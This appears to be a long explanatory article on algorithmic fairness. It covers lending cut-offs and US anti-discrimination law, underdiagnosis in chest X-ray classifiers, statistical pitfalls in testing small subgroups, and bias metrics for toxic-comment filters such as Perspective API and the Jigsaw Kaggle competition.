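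Separate cut-offs can also hurt the people they are supposed to help. A borrower who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. Suppose a default lowers a credit score by twice as much as repayment raises it. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above about 67%. Loans to people with a chance between 67% and 82% lose money for the lender but improve borrowers' scores on average, while loans to people below 67% hurt both lender and borrowers. Whether a lower cut-off helps a group therefore depends on how far the lender lowers it.

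One reply is that the lender's break-even point reflects only the lender's gains and losses. An applicant who needs a car to get to work may lose far more from a refusal than the lender would have earned in interest. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cut-off is not always best, and say that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. But they would justify such standards by their consequences rather than by whether they equalise error rates.

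People with equal scores can also carry different risks, as the earlier example of a bank that scores applicants by postcode showed. In the example of the useless score, everyone in group B appears to have an 80% chance of repaying, but a lender with better information would see that many of them are safer than people it approves in group A.

Statistics on scores, race and repayment may not settle which side is right. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which these statistics are identical. In one, the best predictor adjusts its estimate using an applicant's group, or a stand-in such as the languages spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, it uses only wealth, which affects repayment and happens to be unevenly distributed. A test based on these statistics would have to classify both predictors as fair or both as unfair. Hardt and colleagues therefore do not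 treat failing their criterion as proof of discrimination.

Average rates in the mortgage market are similarly hard to interpret. In a 2025 working paper, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues report that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans both to be refused a mortgage and to default on one. The higher refusal rate could suggest that lenders are too strict with Black applicants, and the higher default rate that they are too lenient. Neither rate shows how lenders treat applicants close to the cut-off.

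In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study rules that define fairness by cause and effect. One such rule requires equal admission rates across groups for students who would graduate if a college admitted them. The paper proves that these rules almost always lead to a policy that is worse for everyone who values both graduation and diversity. The college could have more of both by deciding how much it values diversity and adding that value to each applicant's expected benefit. This would still produce a lower cut-off for the under-represented group. The paper's argument therefore allows separate cut-offs but opposes using a formal criterion to choose them.

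### Rules that reject the safest applicants

Hardt and colleagues' cut-offs favour safer applicants within each group. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proved that under a different fairness criterion, equal precision across groups, it can be optimal to favour the riskier applicants within a group. In lending, equal precision means that approved applicants in each group repay at the same rate.

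Suppose group A has 1,000 applicants, all with an 85% chance of repaying. Group B has 50 applicants with a 98% chance and 50 with an 85% chance. All of them are above the break-even point of 82%, so an unconstrained lender would approve everyone. The repayment rate would then be 85% in A and 91.5% in B. A lender required to equalize these rates cannot raise the rate in A, because everyone there has the same chance. To lend in both groups, it has to lower the rate in B to 85% by refusing the 50 safest applicants.

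The lender would do this even though those 50 loans would earn $800 on the earlier assumptions. Lending to all of A and the riskier half of B earns $3,150, compared with $950 from lending only to B. Requiring equal precision would therefore hurt the best applicants in the smaller group without helping anyone in the larger one.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extended these results to a much wider range of criteria. They looked for decision rules that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that any rule that is better for the decision maker is less fair, and any fairer rule is worse for the decision maker. Their analysis covers partial as well as complete fairness, and includes criteria that give priority to the worst-off group instead of requiring equality.

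They found that the optimal rules always use cut-offs on each person's probability of success, set separately for each group. Some rules accept people above a cut-off, some accept people below one, and some combine the two. Rules that favour people with a lower chance of success can arise when the fairness measure accounts for how a decision affects different people. For instance, a loan may help someone who repays it and harm someone who defaults, but demographic parity counts both approvals as equally good.

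The result holds however a developer builds the system, because changing the training data, adding a fairness penalty during training and adjusting the cut-offs afterwards all have the same best possible trade-off between performance and fairness. There is good reason to doubt a criterion if the best way to satisfy it is to refuse the safest members of a group, so lenders should not necessarily adopt the optimal rules.

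### When fairness costs less in the long run

Studies that use old records assume that lending does not change the borrowers. But a loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or leave someone with a debt they cannot repay. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether a policy that looks more expensive on existing data can cost less once it has changed the people who apply.

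In one model, a lender chooses how much weight to give fairness, applies the resulting cut-offs, and later faces the same population with new scores. Under one version of fairness, which minimises the burden on the worst-off group, giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's approval rate. The fairer policy can then be better for the lender too, if disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point would later cost it less after being approved than after being refused.

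The condition is stricter if fairness means equal burdens, because a lender can equalise them by approving fewer people in the advantaged group. Its later gains from the disadvantaged group must then exceed its losses from the advantaged group. In tests on FICO data where refusals cost the lender nothing, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse than some fairer policy when both the lender's losses and fairness were counted. These results depend on assumptions about how much repayments raise scores and defaults lower them.

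Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender's metric can improve because borrowers are worse off. A lender that minimises prediction errors instead of financial losses counts refusing a creditworthy person as an error. When bad loans ruin borrowers' credit, refusing those borrowers next time is more likely to be correct, so the lender's measured error falls.

### What US law allows

US lenders could not lawfully use four of the five policies in Hardt and colleagues' study, because those policies set cut-offs by race. The fifth uses one cut-off for everyone. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination against credit applicants on grounds including race, sex, religion and national origin. The Federal Reserve says that credit-scoring models must exclude race, ethnicity, national origin and sex, and may use age only in limited ways. The ban applies even to cut-offs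 that would help a minority.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 similarly forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore cannot correct a test that predicts less well for one racial group by giving that group a lower pass mark.

A single cut-off can still break the law if it has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, which lawyers call disparate impact. Corbett-Davies and Goel trace this doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. The court ruled against the company without having to decide whether it intended to discriminate. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the disparity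 would have been legal.

The federal government retreated from this doctrine in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. But a presidential order cannot repeal a statute, and the doctrine is part of federal employment law. Some states, including Illinois and California, also have broader disparate-impact laws.

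Lenders may have more freedom to set cut-offs by neighbourhood. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fairness Goals* describes a proposal to lower the required credit score in lower-income areas, so that creditworthy people there have the same access to credit as those elsewhere. It warns that this would impose costs on lenders and borrowers. *One threshold doesn't fit all* found that the cost to lenders was smaller than their gain from switching to machine-learning models. But profit alone would not lead a lender to do both, because it could adopt the better models without lowering the cut-off and keep the whole gain.

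The study suggests testing the idea through Special Purpose Credit Programs, which the law allows lenders to set up for underserved groups. The bureau's November 2025 proposal would stop for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join such programmes, but it does not list neighbourhood income.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can also try to reduce disparities without separate cut-offs. In a discrimination case, a court may ask whether a different policy could have achieved the lender's aims with less inequality. Lawyers call such a policy a less discriminatory alternative, and Wilms and Heitz describe a legal obligation to search for one.

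Such a search can succeed because models with similar overall performance often differ in their results for each group, as the 50 chest X-ray classifiers described earlier did. A lender could train many models, discard those that would earn much less, and choose the one whose approval rates for creditworthy people are most similar across groups. It would apply the same model and cut-off to everyone. The lender would still need to know or estimate the race of people in its test data, which is difficult outside mortgage lending because US lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race.

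Better models alone may not close the gap between groups. *One threshold doesn't fit all* found that machine learning identified creditworthy people more accurately in every group, but remained more accurate for the majority. The Philadelphia Fed found that people in lower-income areas had less access to credit even when lenders used more sophisticated models.

A failed search also doesn't prove that no better alternative exists, since the lender may not have tried the right models. Wilms and Heitz's method calculates the best trade-off between profit and fairness that any decision rule could achieve. It needs only a good estimate of how repayment probabilities are distributed in each group. If a lender's policy is close to that limit, it can't be improved much. But the limit includes rules that use group membership, so a policy well short of it may still be the best the law allows.

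The legal distinction between using race and ignoring it can also be hard to maintain. In an example from Wilms and Heitz, a model trained with a fairness penalty learned to apply different cut-offs to different groups, even though it had no access to the protected trait. A model can do this by using other information correlated with group membership. Someone who examined only its inputs would conclude that it treated every group alike.

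## Chest X-ray models and the groups an average hides

A hospital can use software that reads chest X-rays to decide which patients a doctor sees first. If the software labels a sick patient healthy, that patient waits longer. In 2021 researchers found that models with good average scores made this mistake more often with women, young people, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for those with low incomes. Later tests suggest that the models ranked Black and white patients about equally well, and that the gap in missed diagnoses came from applying the same threshold to both groups.

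Hospitals may not record the traits that most affect a model's performance, such as whether a patient has a pacemaker, so researchers have begun to search for groups that no one has defined in advance and for which the model performs poorly. Results for smaller groups depend more on chance. Some methods for equalizing a model's performance across groups also make it worse for every group.

### Sick patients labelled healthy

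In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of X-rays, separately and combined. The models' average results across all the diagnoses in each collection matched or came close to the best published at the time.

| Collection | Images | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
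| MIMIC-CXR (a Boston hospital) | 371,858 | 0.834 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 223,648 | 0.805 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US National Institutes of Health) | 112,120 | 0.835 |
| All three | 707,626 | 0.859 |

Each collection has a label called "no finding", for X-rays with none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients the model gives this label. To calculate it, the researchers used one threshold for everyone, chosen to maximize an aggregate metric, the F1 score over all patients.

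Only MIMIC-CXR records race and insurance. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. Women account for 48% of the images, Black patients for 19% of images with a recorded race, and people under 20 for about 2%, so small group size cannot fully explain the higher rates.

The models often missed disease at higher rates in patients who belonged to two of these groups than in patients who belonged to one. They missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combinations did not always have the highest rates. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a newer kind of model on MIMIC-CXR and found that underdiagnosis rates for women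 over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and people over 80. The dataset comes from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses its scientists are studying, and it includes very few people over 80.

### Base rates and doubtful labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the make-up of the data could produce such gaps. Depending on race, 7% to 9% of women over 40 in CheXpert had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. An unclear X-ray is therefore more likely to be normal if the patient is young.

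A model can take a patient's age into account even if age isn't one of its inputs. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, used a program that estimated age from real X-rays with a typical error of about seven years. If a model gives young people higher scores for "no finding", a single threshold will classify more of them as healthy, including more of those who are sick.

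Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues knew that base rates differed, but argued that underdiagnosis rates should still be equal, because a model that misses more of a group's sick members puts that group at a disadvantage, whatever the reason. They also found that another measure showed the opposite pattern. Among patients the model called healthy, a smaller share of women than men were actually sick, and a smaller share of young people than old.

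A model can be twice as likely to miss illness in a sick young patient as in a sick older one and still give young patients much more reliable clean results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young patients are sick, and the model calls 30% of the sick patients and 90% of the others healthy. It then gives 720 young patients a clean result, of whom 90, or 12.5%, are sick. Suppose 800 of 1,000 older patients are sick, and the model calls 15% of the sick patients and 70% of the others healthy. It then gives 260 older patients a clean result, of whom 120, or 46%, are sick.

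Bernhardt and colleagues also questioned the labels. If doctors have overlooked disease more often in one group, their mistakes are in both the training data and the test data. The test would then count a model as correct for repeating those mistakes and wrong for detecting the disease. Such errors would make the measured rates less reliable, but they do not easily explain the gap. A model that detected overlooked disease would seem to overdiagnose the group, but the study found less overdiagnosis in the groups that had more underdiagnosis.

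Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took that pattern as evidence of selective bias, since a model that was only less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. But a threshold poorly suited to the group would produce the same pattern, because moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Two later studies support the threshold explanation for race. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2021 study, again found more underdiagnosis among Black patients than white patients at a fixed threshold, but no significant difference in AUROC or calibration error. Sutariya and Petersen reproduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis and found no significant gap in AUROC. An evaluator who compared only AUROC by race would have missed the gap in underdiagnosis.

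Corbett-Davies and Goel think that equal risks deserve equal treatment, and anyone who agrees might accept a gap of this kind. But calibration is measured against the labels, so it is only as reliable as they are. In MIMIC-CXR, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 reports that the program had marked "no finding", and that label was correct for only 64.1% of them. The program's accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity. It was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst, so poor labels may explain part of the age gap.

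### Groups that nobody named

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for groups that hospital records do not identify. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart, using a version of CheXpert with unusually detailed records. The model was 87% accurate on 22,281 test images, but it found only 47% of the enlarged hearts.

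They searched for groups in three steps:

1. CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on pictures and captions, converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
2. The researchers add the heart model's own prediction for that X-ray.
3. A clustering algorithm puts X-rays with similar numbers into the same group. The researchers fitted it to one set of X-rays and then used it to sort the test images.

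This produced 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images. These groups differed from one another much more than groups defined by sex, age, race, camera angle and other recorded details did.

| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| True positive rate | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Base rate | 0.10 to 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.61 |

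Groupings are hard to check when there is no correct answer to compare them with, so Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on X-rays they had altered. They added a bright vertical line, a hospital tag or both to some images, mostly those showing an enlarged heart, so that a model would learn to rely on these marks. The method had no information about the marks, but it separated the images according to which marks they had, if any. In the real data, the researchers compared each group with the records and found that in many groups the images shared a camera angle or many of the patients had tubes and other devices. One of the worst-served groups included many patients with pacemakers.

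The accuracy figures exaggerate how much the model's ability varied. A model that always predicted a normal heart would be 92% accurate in a group with a base rate of 8% and 39% accurate in one with a base rate of 61%. Base rates do not distort the true positive rate in this way, and it differed significantly in seven of the 15 groups. But only one group had a significantly different AUROC.

That group also had the lowest accuracy, 0.61. The model labeled nearly every heart in it enlarged, so its true and false positive rates were both 98%. These extreme rates are partly a product of the method, because the clustering used the model's predictions and could therefore group these images together. Grouping images with similar scores also tends to lower AUROC within the group, since the easiest comparisons are between high and low scores. A hospital can still learn from the result that about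 four in ten of these positive predictions were wrong, but it is weak evidence that the patients share a hidden trait.

The groups also depend on the tool that describes the images. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on medical images left the gaps about as large, but several groups were then associated with lung disease. Some groups had no recorded feature that explained them. A hospital could still send those patients' X-rays to a specialist, though it would not know what to fix in the model.

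Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on the group with many pacemakers, and its balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

*SubROC* searches for groups defined by combinations of recorded attributes, such as women who live in rural areas. These groups are easy to describe and act on, but it cannot find groups defined by attributes the dataset does not include.

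### How chance affects small groups

Suppose a model finds 80% of the sick patients in a group. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ number of sick patients).

For a measured rate of 80% among 50 sick patients, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 5,000 sick patients, the margin is about 1 point. Halving the margin takes four times as many sick patients, and a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 5% has only 50.

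Combining attributes quickly reduces the number of patients in each group. Two sexes, four age bands, five racial groups and three kinds of insurance make 120 combinations. Even if 5,000 sick patients were spread evenly across them, each combination would have only about 42.

Average performance can be badly misleading. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that look for pancreatic tumours on CT scans, using 85,355 scans from six collections. It reports severe racial disparities, with eight of the 12 models finding no tumours in Black patients in the collection used to compare races.

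The published percentages show that this comparison included only two scans of Black patients with tumours and one of a Pacific Islander with a tumour. Every model's true positive rate is either 0% or 50% for Black patients and either 0% or 100% for Pacific Islanders, and the F1 scores fit only these counts. One model found 60% of the tumours in Asian patients. If it were equally good for Black patients, it would still miss both tumours 16% of the time. Agreement between the models adds little evidence, because they all examined the same two scans.

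The margin formula above fails in such cases because it gives a margin of zero when a model finds neither of two tumours, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, gives a range of 0% to 66% for the share of tumours found. The models may well be worse for Black patients, but there is too little data to tell. The results for people aged 20 and under in another collection also depend on only two tumours.

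The evidence for other findings in the benchmark is stronger. One model found 71% of 28 tumours on scans taken as contrast dye passed through the veins, but only 14% of 36 tumours on scans without dye. It found 42% of 96 tumours in people aged 21 to 40 and 70% of 162 tumours in people over 80. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce differences this large.

### Testing many groups at once

An evaluator who tests enough groups will find a gap even in a model that serves them all equally well. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of the 20 tests would be 0.25%.

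This correction makes real gaps harder to detect. In a group with 50 sick patients, a true positive rate would have to differ from 80% by about 17 points to count as significant, compared with 11 without the correction. Bissoto and colleagues used it, so some of the AUROC gaps they could not confirm may be real.

Sutariya and Petersen's software, meval, uses the slightly less strict Holm–Bonferroni method. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. To limit the number of tests, meval compares each group only with people who differ from it on every attribute. For 120 groups, this takes 120 tests, while comparing every pair would take 7,140. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This comparison leaves out older women and younger men, so it cannot show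 whether a gap is due to sex or age.

Evaluators can also mislead themselves if they look through the results first and then test only the group that looks worst. *SubROC* guards against this by searching for groups in one part of the data and testing them in another. It compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and the same balance of positives and negatives, so that a difference in base rates isn't mistaken for a difference in performance.

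Some metrics, including AUPRC and F1, are unsuitable for comparing groups however many patients there are, because they depend on the base rate. Chen and colleagues used F1 to compare age groups. In one of their collections, the published percentages imply that 162 of 164 scans of people over 80 showed a tumour, compared with 96 of 487 scans of people aged 21 to 40. A model that flagged every scan would have an F1 score of 99% in the older group and 33% in the younger one. Many of the models scored above 90% for people over 80 but still did worse than a model that flagged every scan.

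Sutariya and Petersen found a similar effect in a model for skin cancer. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups, but the differences mostly followed the groups' base rates, and AUROC did not differ significantly. They also warn that the most common measure of calibration error tends to be larger in smaller samples, so a model can appear to be worse calibrated for a minority when it is not. Their software includes a version of the measure that corrects for this.

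### Equality at a lower level

A developer who has confirmed a gap may try to close it by requiring equal performance. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this often leads to levelling down. They imagine a lung-cancer model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Developers can reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A gap may remain when the false alarms reach an unacceptable level. The developers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, which misses more of their cancers without helping any Black patients.

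Developers may make one group worse off without intending to when they narrow a gap between groups. Equal opportunity requires groups to have the same true positive rate but does not say how high it should be. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets this requirement, and changing predictions for borderline cases in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that both narrowed gaps by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Researchers often report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell whether anyone is worse off.

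In the earlier hospital example, the model found 171 of 180 ill patients in group A and 14 of 35 in group B. If both true positive rates were set at 80%, the model would find 14 more ill patients in group B and miss 27 more in group A.

Zhang and colleagues trained chest X-ray models using three methods that penalise a model for treating groups differently, and gradually increased the penalty. With a large enough penalty, the models satisfied equalized odds across ethnic groups, but AUROC fell and calibration worsened for every group. Whenever the true positive rate rose, the false positive rate rose too.

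Methods designed to help the worst-served group did not harm everyone in this way, but none significantly outperformed simple balancing, which samples each group equally often during training. Zhang and colleagues tested only methods that act during training, so other kinds could still do better.

Levelling down is sometimes defensible. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a county in Oregon that temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, in support of equal rights. It can also be fair to take funding from men's college sports if there is not enough to give women's teams the same. But finding cancer in one patient doesn't usually prevent a doctor from finding it in another.

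### Setting a minimum instead

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend requiring a minimum rate for every group, such as a true positive rate of 80%. Developers then gain nothing by making the model worse for a group that already exceeds the minimum. In the hospital example, they would raise the rate in group B to 80% and leave group A at 95%, which would cause more false alarms in group B.

This proposal has practical difficulties. Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrate the proposal by adjusting the cut-off separately for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that such cut-offs are hard to estimate for small groups and that people do not always report their race consistently. A hospital that tested 50 sick patients from a group could not reliably tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%. If it had a fixed number of follow-up appointments, it might also have to take some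 from one group to reach the minimum rate in another.

Zhang and colleagues instead favour the model that estimates risk most accurately, with the same risk threshold for everyone. They say that some gaps do not need correcting because disease is harder to detect in some groups, such as older people with several illnesses. They also want developers to report calibration and several other metrics for each group, and to investigate what causes a gap before trying to remove it. But a single threshold could leave sick Black patients more likely to get a wrong "no finding", which was the original complaint. A hospital has to decide whether it cares more about treating equal risks equally or about missing the same share of sick people in each group.

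Better training may reduce the need to choose between overall accuracy and narrowing the gaps among groups. Moroianu and colleagues generated more than 565,000 artificial X-rays, balanced by sex and race, and trained models on them first and then on real ones. In tests on more than 137,000 X-rays from five institutions, accuracy rose by 6.5% and the gap in underdiagnosis shrank by 19.3%, though about four-fifths of the gap remained.

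## Toxic-comment filters and scores that include the groups

Developers can change a metric so that a better score requires serving particular groups better. Developers of filters for abusive online comments have tried adding the groups' results to the overall score and ranking filters by their results for the group they serve worst. Either method can change which filter ranks first. But both protect only the groups that someone has decided to measure, and both rely on labels that annotators usually decide by vote.

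### Harmless comments with high scores

Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, developed Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity so that websites can review the worst ones. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

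These filters can give high scores to harmless comments that mention certain groups. Vasserman's *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides about Jigsaw's work, gives examples from a model trained without correction. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a plain definition of "Muslim" scored 0.46. Elsewhere in the slides, "Shut up. You're an idiot!" scores 0.9.

Jigsaw's model had learned to treat words about race, religion or gender as signs of abuse, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*. Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels and the model did well on the test set, but users later found the problem. A second audit then showed that raters had labelled as toxic most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender.

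Such errors barely lower overall AUROC if few comments mention the group. In a collection that Jigsaw published in 2019, about 11,000 of the 450,000 comments checked for references to identity groups, or 2.4%, mention gay or lesbian people. Suppose 2% of harmless comments do, and a filter ranks them against toxic comments no better than chance. If it ranks 97% of all other pairs of harmless and toxic comments correctly, its overall AUROC is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.961, less than 0.01 below the 0.97 it would have without the fault.

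### Three comparisons for each group

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed calculating AUROC on selected parts of the test set. For each group, they separated the comments that mention it from the rest, which they called the background. They then compared toxic and harmless comments in three ways.

| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low value means |
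|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUROC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The filter cannot tell toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Mention the group | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention the group | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

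The last two work like the cross-group AUROC that Kallus and Zhou applied to recidivism scores. Every pair includes a comment about the group, so results for other groups cannot obscure the group's own.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on 77,000 sentences they generated from simple templates and 50 identity terms. Half of the sentences were toxic. Jigsaw had built the later version of Perspective to reduce the bias.

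| Term | Subgroup AUROC, first version | BPSN, first version | BNSP, first version | BPSN, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first version of the filter scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence without the word in 57% of pairs. AUROC among sentences containing the word was still 0.98, because the filter almost always scored the toxic ones higher than the harmless ones, even though it scored both too high.

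A filter can score toxic comments above harmless ones and still score harmless comments about one group higher than other harmless comments. Borkan and colleagues measure this with the average equality gap, which compares pairs of harmless comments, one about the group and one from the background data. The gap is 0 if either comment is equally likely to score higher, and 0.5 if the one about the group always does. For "gay", the gap was 0.48 in the first version and 0.47 in the later one. Harmless sentences with the word still outscored other harmless sentences in 97% of pairs, although BPSN had risen from 0.57 to 0.84. A website with a low threshold would still flag them more often than other harmless sentences.

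Jigsaw's correction added 4,620 non-toxic examples from Wikipedia to 127,820 training comments, according to Vasserman. Borkan and colleagues found that, on real comments, it helped mainly with those under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst and where Jigsaw had added most of the new examples. Results did not improve for comments that mentioned Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples.

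### The Jigsaw competition score

Borkan and colleagues warned that a single metric was likely to hide important information. But a competition needs one number to rank its entries. In 2019 Jigsaw ran a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and scored filters on overall AUROC and the three measures for each of nine groups, 28 numbers in all. The groups were men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness.

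The score first combines the nine values of each measure into a power mean:

M = [(m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m₉ᵖ) ÷ 9]^(1/p), with p = −5.

Here m₁ to m₉ are the groups' values. With p = 1 this would be the ordinary mean, and as p becomes more negative the result approaches the lowest value. At −5, a small gain for a group at 0.60 counts about 16 times as much as the same gain for a group at 0.95. The final score gives the four parts equal weight:

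score = 0.25 × (overall AUROC + M for subgroup AUROC + M for BPSN + M for BNSP).

Suppose there are only three groups, and two filters both have power means of 0.95 for subgroup AUROC and BNSP.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| BPSN for the three groups | 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.80 |
| Ordinary mean of BPSN | 0.833 | 0.820 |
| Power mean of BPSN | 0.721 | 0.819 |
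| Final score | 0.898 | 0.920 |

Filter 1 has the higher overall AUROC and would also have the higher group-balanced average of BPSN. Filter 2 wins the competition because its lowest group score is much higher.

More than 3,000 teams took part. CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) lists scores of 0.947 for 4th place, 0.942 for 208th and 0.911 for 2,111th. According to Vasserman, the winners used BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, and weighted training comments by the identities they mentioned. The metric thus encouraged competitors to work on how their models treated the groups. But hundreds of entries were within 0.005 of each other, and the final score does not show which of them treated a particular group best.

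The score can also rise without any improvement for the weakest group. If filter 1's three other parts rose to 0.99, it would score 0.923 and beat filter 2, although its BPSN for the weakest group would still be 0.60. Competitors could not gain much by lowering the scores of all comments about a group, because BNSP would fall as BPSN rose. But they had no incentive to fix errors for groups outside the nine. Transgender people were not among the nine, although another harmless sentence in Vasserman's slides, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation", has a score of 0.52.

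The groups are also defined by what a comment mentions, not by who wrote it. A filter that misclassified comments written in a minority group's slang could still get a high score if those comments did not name the group.

Small changes to the calculation can affect which improvements raise a model's score. OpenAI's MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, includes this competition. Its *grade.py* rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUROCs. A harmless comment with a prediction of 0.49 then counts the same as one with 0.01, so an agent can't improve its score by correcting a bias that raises predictions for harmless comments but leaves them below 0.5.

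### Training for the worst-served group

Researchers turned the same comments into a benchmark called CivilComments, part of the *WILDS* collection (2020). It ranks filters by worst-group accuracy across 16 overlapping groups, which are the toxic and harmless comments that mention each of eight identities. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which tests a new training method, still uses this measure.

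Dividing the groups by label matters because most comments are harmless. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the training data in which only 11.3% of comments are toxic. A filter that approved everything would therefore look accurate for every identity, but its accuracy on toxic comments, and so its worst-group accuracy, would be zero. For comments about Muslims, accuracy on harmless comments is the true negative rate, and accuracy on toxic ones is the true positive rate. Worst-group accuracy therefore uses the same rates as equalized odds, but improving it means raising the lowest rate rather than making the rates equal across identities.

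Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest, instead of the average over all comments. It is the method that did so well on the celebrity photographs described earlier. Training repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the average loss for each group.
2. Give more weight to the groups with a high loss and less to the others.
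3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.

Its results on CivilComments are less dramatic. The table gives worst-group accuracy from Idrissi and colleagues, Mahajan and colleagues, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Idrissi and colleagues | 61.3% | 69.9% |
| Mahajan and colleagues, all groups in training | 61.0% | 64.7% |
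| Mahajan and colleagues, one group missing from training | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, no group labels | 63.2% | 61.5% |

Group DRO did not help in the last case because, without group labels, it can only treat toxic and harmless comments as the two groups.

When one group was missing from training, average accuracy was 80.4% with ordinary training and 80.1% with group DRO. A developer who chose by the average would pick ordinary training, gaining 0.3 points overall but losing 5.7 for the worst-served group. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports a similar conflict on CivilComments, where ordinary training had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

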